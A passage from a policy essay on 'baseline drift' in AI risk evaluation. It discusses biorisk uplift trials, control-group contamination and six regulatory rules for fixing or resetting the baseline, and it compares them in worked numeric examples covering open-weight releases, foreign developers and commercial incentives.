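This contamination usually makes a model look less dangerous because it raises the control score. Suppose a share *c* of the control group in Anthropic's trial had secretly received the full help of Opus 4. The control group's average would have been 25(1 − *c*) + 63*c*, and the measured uplift would have fallen as follows.

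| Share of control group with the model's help | Control score | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 28.8 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 32.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 44.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 1.0 |

A few control participants who break the rules and use AI make little difference, but AI answers that a search engine shows to the whole group could make the measured uplift much too low. The opposite error is also possible, because people who have come to rely on AI may search less well without it, which would lower the control score and exaggerate the uplift.

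### Ways to preserve an old baseline

Active Site showed that researchers can keep most AI out of a control group if they closely supervise the setting. It gave participants laptops and phones for study hours, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and let people read online forums but not post questions. A stricter trial could use an archived copy of the web from before ChatGPT. But both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so an archive without videos would weaken the control group and make AI look more useful than it is.

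To compare a new model with the AI of 2023, researchers need models from 2023, which developers may have withdrawn. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a study that stopped without collecting any data because the hosting company's system could not find gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had committed in advance to testing that hosted copy, and their plan forbade a substitute. Anyone can still run gpt-oss on their own hardware, but only the developer of a closed model can preserve access to it. Even if an old model is still available, people may get more out of it than its first users did, because they have learned to write better prompts.

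The models people use can also change during a trial. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, which made the trial more realistic but harder to repeat.

Reusing stored control results is cheaper than recruiting a new control group. A developer could compare the scores of participants using each new model with the 25 percent that Anthropic's control group scored. But the task would have to stay secret, and the participants and grading would have to remain comparable. Deloitte changed its grading rubric between rounds of Anthropic's trial, so Anthropic had to restate the uplift from Sonnet 3.7. Researchers can regrade a stored plan, but laboratory work is hard to regrade without detailed records. Few developers had results to store. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with a human uplift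 trial.

Using a new control group for each trial avoids comparing people from different years, but the control groups' own habits differ from one year to the next. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial that added newly randomised courses in each of three terms, which let the researchers account for changes in how much students already used AI. This design is a good way to measure what a new tool adds to current practice, but that baseline changes over time.

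Using several control groups lets researchers report both the total uplift and the gain over the previous model. Anthropic's 2026 virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview included a control group and a group with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's safety report. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos. People with Mythos averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6.

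The main drawback is the number of people required. Active Site calculated that it needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. A trial with four groups of that size would need 300 people and, at 156 scheduled hours each, nearly 47,000 hours of their time.

Detecting a small improvement over an existing model requires far more participants. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a rise from 40.4 to 45.4 percent would require about 1,700 in each group. A small trial that uses a strong model as the control will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if the new model is somewhat more dangerous. Treating such a result as proof of safety would lead to baseline drift.

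For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and recorded solutions such as standardised task sets and evaluation systems with tracked versions. If developers shared these, they could split the cost and compare results more easily, though a widely shared task is also more likely to leak.

### What a trial shows about real-world risk

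Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and its materials, and tested the main skills separately. Someone who passed every task might still be unable to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or complete the whole process. But a real group could have more than eight weeks, better training and more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

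Written trials leave out even more of the practical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that companies' existing tests made AI-assisted weapons development plausible but were not strong evidence that amateurs could do it. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

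If AI raised the 6.6 percent success rate in Active Site's control group by a factor of 1.4, about 9 people in 100 would complete the core tasks instead of 7. The effect on real-world risk also depends on how many people attempt such work, whether AI encourages more of them to try, and how much harm one success could do, none of which an uplift trial measures.

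## Rules for fixing or resetting a baseline, compared

A developer or regulator who wants to stop baseline drift can choose from at least six rules, but nobody has worked one out in detail for AI. Ziosi and colleagues list the difficulty among the field's open problems. They say developers need a measure of risk that is comparable between companies and captures risk accumulating across the industry. They offer no solution, because they think the people directly involved may be better placed to find one. Williams and colleagues leave remedies to later briefs.

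The Frontier Model Forum sees serious faults in both fixed and moving baselines and concludes that the industry needs common practices. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all companies that such rules would bind.

### Six rules and who supports them

Freezing the baseline at a date is the simplest rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed years in some weapons thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for keeping earlier models out of the baseline, though it names no date. It accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns that relying on this alone could let total risk grow exponentially. It is strictest about open weights, saying that developers should never make an open-weight release depend on a comparison with their previous one, which it calls a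 "slippery slope".

A regulator could also reset the baseline only on a schedule, say every five years, and publish its reasons each time. This rule has no clear proponent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can review their thresholds periodically, which is much looser.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the safety buffers that regulators require of banks, proposes almost the opposite, a measure whose baseline moves with the leading system. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach. A factor of 1 means the model is as autonomous, or as widely used, as the leading system. If someone releases a system that is twice as autonomous, the old leader's autonomy factor falls to 0.5 and its score halves, although the model is as dangerous as before. Training compute stays on a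 fixed scale, which limits the drift.

Another rule sets one cumulative allowance for all releases, and each release uses up part of it. This rule also lacks a clear proponent, though others have proposed different kinds of "risk budgets". *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the components of a single AI system. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) mention budgets as a way to balance safety against cost in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford. They also point out that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, which is the best argument for a shared allowance.

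An absolute ceiling has more support. Caputo and colleagues would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and bar developers from deploying any system whose expected harm they cannot reduce to an acceptable level. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank critique of Anthropic's original policy, recommends basing thresholds on the risks society tolerates from other industries and stating them as an absolute amount above a given baseline, not as a percentage.

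Some industries have had ceilings for decades. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. These limits apply to each flight-hour or plant, so the total risk can still grow as flights or plants are added. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years, and a fleet ten times as large would average one a year. A ceiling for AI would therefore stop drift only if it covered all models together.

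Developers could instead report two results for every model, one against a world without modern AI and one against the models already available. Alaga and Chen take a step in this direction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, where they recommend that developers state which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* goes further and objects to comparing a model only with other models.

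The last rule lets the baseline move only towards safety. It is modelled on GAMAB, the European railway principle of "globally at least as good". Williams et al. and Ziosi et al. both cite GAMAB as a precedent, but neither proposes it for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's only suggested remedy is similar. Developers would commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current ones, and would share enough about their safeguards to make that possible. But the forum does not explain what happens if the industry's standards fall. If developers may then lower their own, the remedy is itself a moving baseline for safeguards.

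### The ten releases under each rule

The opening example began with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and let each release add 0.5. Suppose one developer a year tries to release a model that adds exactly that much. The regulator could rebase every five years, grant a total allowance of 2, or add a ceiling of 3 to a moving baseline. Under the railway principle, the first model sets the standard for the rest.

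The table shows the first release each rule blocks and the yearly risk after ten years, in chances per 10,000. The misuse columns assume that wrongdoers always use the most dangerous model, so only that model's risk counts. The accident columns assume that each model brings a separate risk.

| Rule | Misuse: first refusal | Misuse: final risk | Accidents: first refusal | Accidents: final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
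| Moving baseline, for comparison | Never | 6.0 | Never | 6.0 |
| Frozen baseline | 2nd | 1.5 | Never | 6.0 |
| Frozen, rebased every five years | 2nd | 2.0 | Never | 6.0 |
| Cumulative allowance of 2 | 5th | 3.0 | 5th | 3.0 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 5th | 3.0 | 5th | 3.0 |
| Both results reported | Never | 6.0 | Never | 6.0 |
| Railway principle | 2nd | 1.5 | Never | 6.0 |

A frozen baseline works very well against misuse but fails completely against accidents, because each of the ten models passes when assessed alone. The railway principle fails in the same way, since ten equally safe trains all pass but together have more accidents than one. Only the allowance and the ceiling limit both kinds of risk, because they require someone to add up the risk.

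The allowance and the ceiling give the same results here only because the starting risk of 1 plus the allowance of 2 equals the ceiling of 3. They differ when the risk changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the starting risk to 2, the ceiling would leave room for two releases, while the allowance would still permit four, bringing the total to 4. A ceiling therefore addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that fixed standards ignore how threats change, but it restricts AI developers because of risks they did not create.

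The interval between rebasings matters more than the original baseline date. If the regulator rebases after every *k* attempted releases, *n* attempts raise the misuse risk to at most *B* + *d* × ⌈*n*/*k*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. After ten years, the maximum risk is 2.0 if the regulator rebases every five years, 3.5 if it rebases every two years, and 6.0 if it rebases every year, which is the same as with a moving baseline. Publishing the reasons for rebasing slows the drift only if someone can reject bad ones.

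Reporting both results makes the drift visible, though it doesn't stop it by itself. In the misuse example, a reader of the tenth report who saw only that the model adds 0.5 to the risk from existing models would have no reason to worry. With both results, the reader would also see that the model adds 5.0 to the risk in a world without those models.

### When the capability is already public

Suppose that after the first release, a developer not bound by the rules publishes weights that raise the misuse risk from 1.5 to 6. Two other developers then want to release models whose risks they cannot reduce with safeguards. One model would give wrongdoers exactly as much help as the published weights, and the other would raise the risk to 6.5.

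| Rule | Equally dangerous model | Slightly more dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline | Allows it | Allows it |
| Frozen baseline | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Frozen, rebased every five years | Refuses it until the next rebasing | Refuses it until the next rebasing |
| Cumulative allowance of 2 | Allows it | Refuses it, if the outside release counts |
| Ceiling of 3 | Refuses it | Refuses it |
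| Both results reported | Allows it | Allows it |
| Railway principle | Refuses it | Refuses it |

This case raises the most serious objection to the frozen baseline, because refusing the equally dangerous model, or demanding costly safeguards for it, may protect nobody. The allowance handles the case better. A model that adds no risk uses none of the allowance, and a model that adds more risk is still refused. But the regulator must count the outside release against the allowance, or 1.5 of it will remain and three more releases could take the risk from 6 to 7.5.

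Many wrongdoers may be unable to switch models, which weakens the objection. In the earlier example, safeguards on the familiar model still stopped 80 out of 100 people. A developer who wants an exception should therefore have to show that a particular safeguard stops almost nobody, not just point to a similar model.

A regulator could keep the frozen baseline and grant such exceptions for a limited time. If wrongdoers proved less able to switch than the developer claimed, the regulator could let the exception lapse, and the developer would have to restore the safeguard. A developer can do that with a closed model but not with published weights, so an open-weight release should face the full test from the start.

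This difference also affects how a cumulative allowance works. A developer could return a closed model's share to the total by withdrawing the model, but publishing a model's weights uses up its share permanently.

### Whether careful developers lose out

The Frontier Model Forum objects that fixed standards may handicap careful developers. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause. The strength of the objection depends on what a company would have to do if it adopted the rule alone.

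Reporting both results requires little more from a company than extra tests and some embarrassment. Freezing the baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous is also easy if the company can still adjust the safeguards, which is roughly OpenAI's position. Freezing the standard for safeguards is much more burdensome. One company cannot run a cumulative allowance for the industry, because its restraint leaves more room for other companies.

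A law that bound every developer in a market would remove most of the handicap within that market. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for something of this kind, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. Such a law would stop drift only if it also fixed the baseline that evaluators compare models with. If the baseline could still move, every company would drift at the same pace.

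### Estimating the total

A ceiling or an allowance requires an estimate of absolute risk, which is hard to make. Researchers can start by estimating the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. Researchers then estimate how language models change each step. Later researchers can reuse the initial estimate as a frozen baseline, without running a trial to recreate conditions before language models.

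The method suits some dangers better than others. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good candidate because people already report many attacks, and because minor harms will probably come before major ones, which would let researchers see how the risk is changing. They find loss of control much harder to quantify because its possible outcomes vary widely. For such risks they recommend tiers based on scenarios, with partial versions of a harm in the lower tiers and the full version at the top. A regulator could then set a ceiling that forbids releases reaching a given tier, though it cannot add tiers together as it can add probabilities.

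Errors in marginal estimates accumulate under a moving baseline. Suppose evaluators underestimate the risk each release adds by 0.2. After ten releases they have missed 2.0, twice the original risk. With a frozen baseline, the estimate for the tenth model contains only the error from its own assessment. That error may be larger than 0.2, because the comparison spans a longer period and it gets harder to keep AI out of control groups.

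Rules can also allow for uncertainty by being stricter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* offers the option of comparing a threshold with the upper end of an estimate's margin of error instead of the average. If each release probably adds 0.5 but could add 1, this would make an allowance of 2 cover two releases instead of four. For open weights, the paper suggests setting thresholds well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. It also recommends that developers investigate small increases further without calling every detectable increase intolerable, which would give them an incentive not to look for increases.

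### Who holds the anchor

A company that sets its own baseline can also move it. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels an important political question, but governments have so far left it to the companies. Whoever takes over that choice needs to know the total risk and have the power to refuse a release.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed regular assessments, based on work with individual companies, of whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. These assessments would measure part of the total risk, which model-by-model rules overlook. But METR depends on companies for access and cannot stop a release.

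Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that US Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws. If those included the laws in California and New York, the bill could remove their rule that a developer may not discount a risk because another AI model already poses it. Congress would then have to write its own baseline or leave that choice to the officials who block models.

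With a cumulative allowance, those officials would also have to decide who may use it. If they approved releases in order of application, developers would hurry to release models before the allowance ran out, and a company that spent an extra year on safety might find nothing left. Officials could reserve shares or auction them, but both methods would put a price on permission to endanger the public. A ceiling has the same problem as the total approaches it.

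### Developers abroad

None of these rules binds a developer in another country unless that country adopts it too. This leaves a large gap, because most of the best open-weight models come from China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal "safe harbor" for American ones. If the conditions for that protection compared American models with the Chinese ones already available, Chinese developers would in effect set the American baseline.

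Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Hall wrote before a planned discussion of AI safety between Presidents Trump and Xi. An agreement between the two countries would cover the developers of nearly all the leading models, but each government would have to trust the other to enforce it.

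Some Chinese developers may accept stricter rules. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, propose a voluntary framework in which tests trigger concern at lower levels of capability for open-weight releases than for closed models. They reason that a closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. Z.AI had released GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, three months before publishing the framework. But the framework shows that companies selling closed models are not the only ones that support caution about open weights.

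A purely domestic rule prevents the country's own developers from raising the level further, and it may slow foreign developers slightly, since they learn from published models. But it cannot hold the total below the level that foreign releases have already reached.

### Who gains from strict rules

Strict rules on open weights would protect the leading American companies from some of their cheapest competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that these companies are warning of danger just as Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Legislation might then be a convenient way for them to control the market.

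Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) makes the accusation more bluntly. In September the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all supported slower development, and the newspaper said they did so to keep their dominance. It noted that their companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is Chinese state media, so it has its own interest in the success of Chinese models.

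Opponents of restrictions also have money at stake. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others warned that such rules could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Meta has published several. Motives do not make a warning wrong, whether it comes from these companies or from Anthropic.

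The rules would favour different developers. A cumulative allowance favours companies that are ready to release first. The railway principle favours companies that can afford the best safeguards, and it disadvantages open-weight developers most, since users can remove the safeguards from their models. A frozen baseline applies the same test to everyone, but open-weight developers will fail it more often for the same reason.

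A regulator can limit the harm to competition by applying the rule only to models near the danger level. Tse and colleagues restrict their framework to open-weight models whose risky capabilities approach or match the best available. Government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI can decide which models qualify, so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on incumbents' claims about their rivals. Neither measure helps a company whose business is publishing the strongest model it can.

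### Moving effort to society's defences

Once dangerous weights are public, better defences can bring the risk down, but blocking later models cannot. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which means preparing well before it nears any ceiling. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among the four factors they use to set thresholds for open weights, along with the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they use it.

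Money that would otherwise go to safeguards with little effect is also better spent on defences. A regulator that let a developer drop such a safeguard could require the developer to spend the savings on screening DNA orders or fixing software faster.

In the example, suppose better defences halve the risk of 6 that followed the outside release. The total is then 3, which is the ceiling, although every copy of the weights is still in circulation. If defences improve further and the risk falls to 2, the ceiling allows two more releases that add 0.5 each. Developers would probably make them, and the risk would return to 3. Under a moving baseline, new releases could cancel the improvement in the same way, and the risk could then keep rising.

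To keep the improvement, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling as defences got better, which applies the railway principle to the total risk instead of to each model. The regulator could also choose to keep only part of the improvement. Lowering the ceiling to 2.5 when the risk reaches 2 would make half of it permanent and leave room for one more release.
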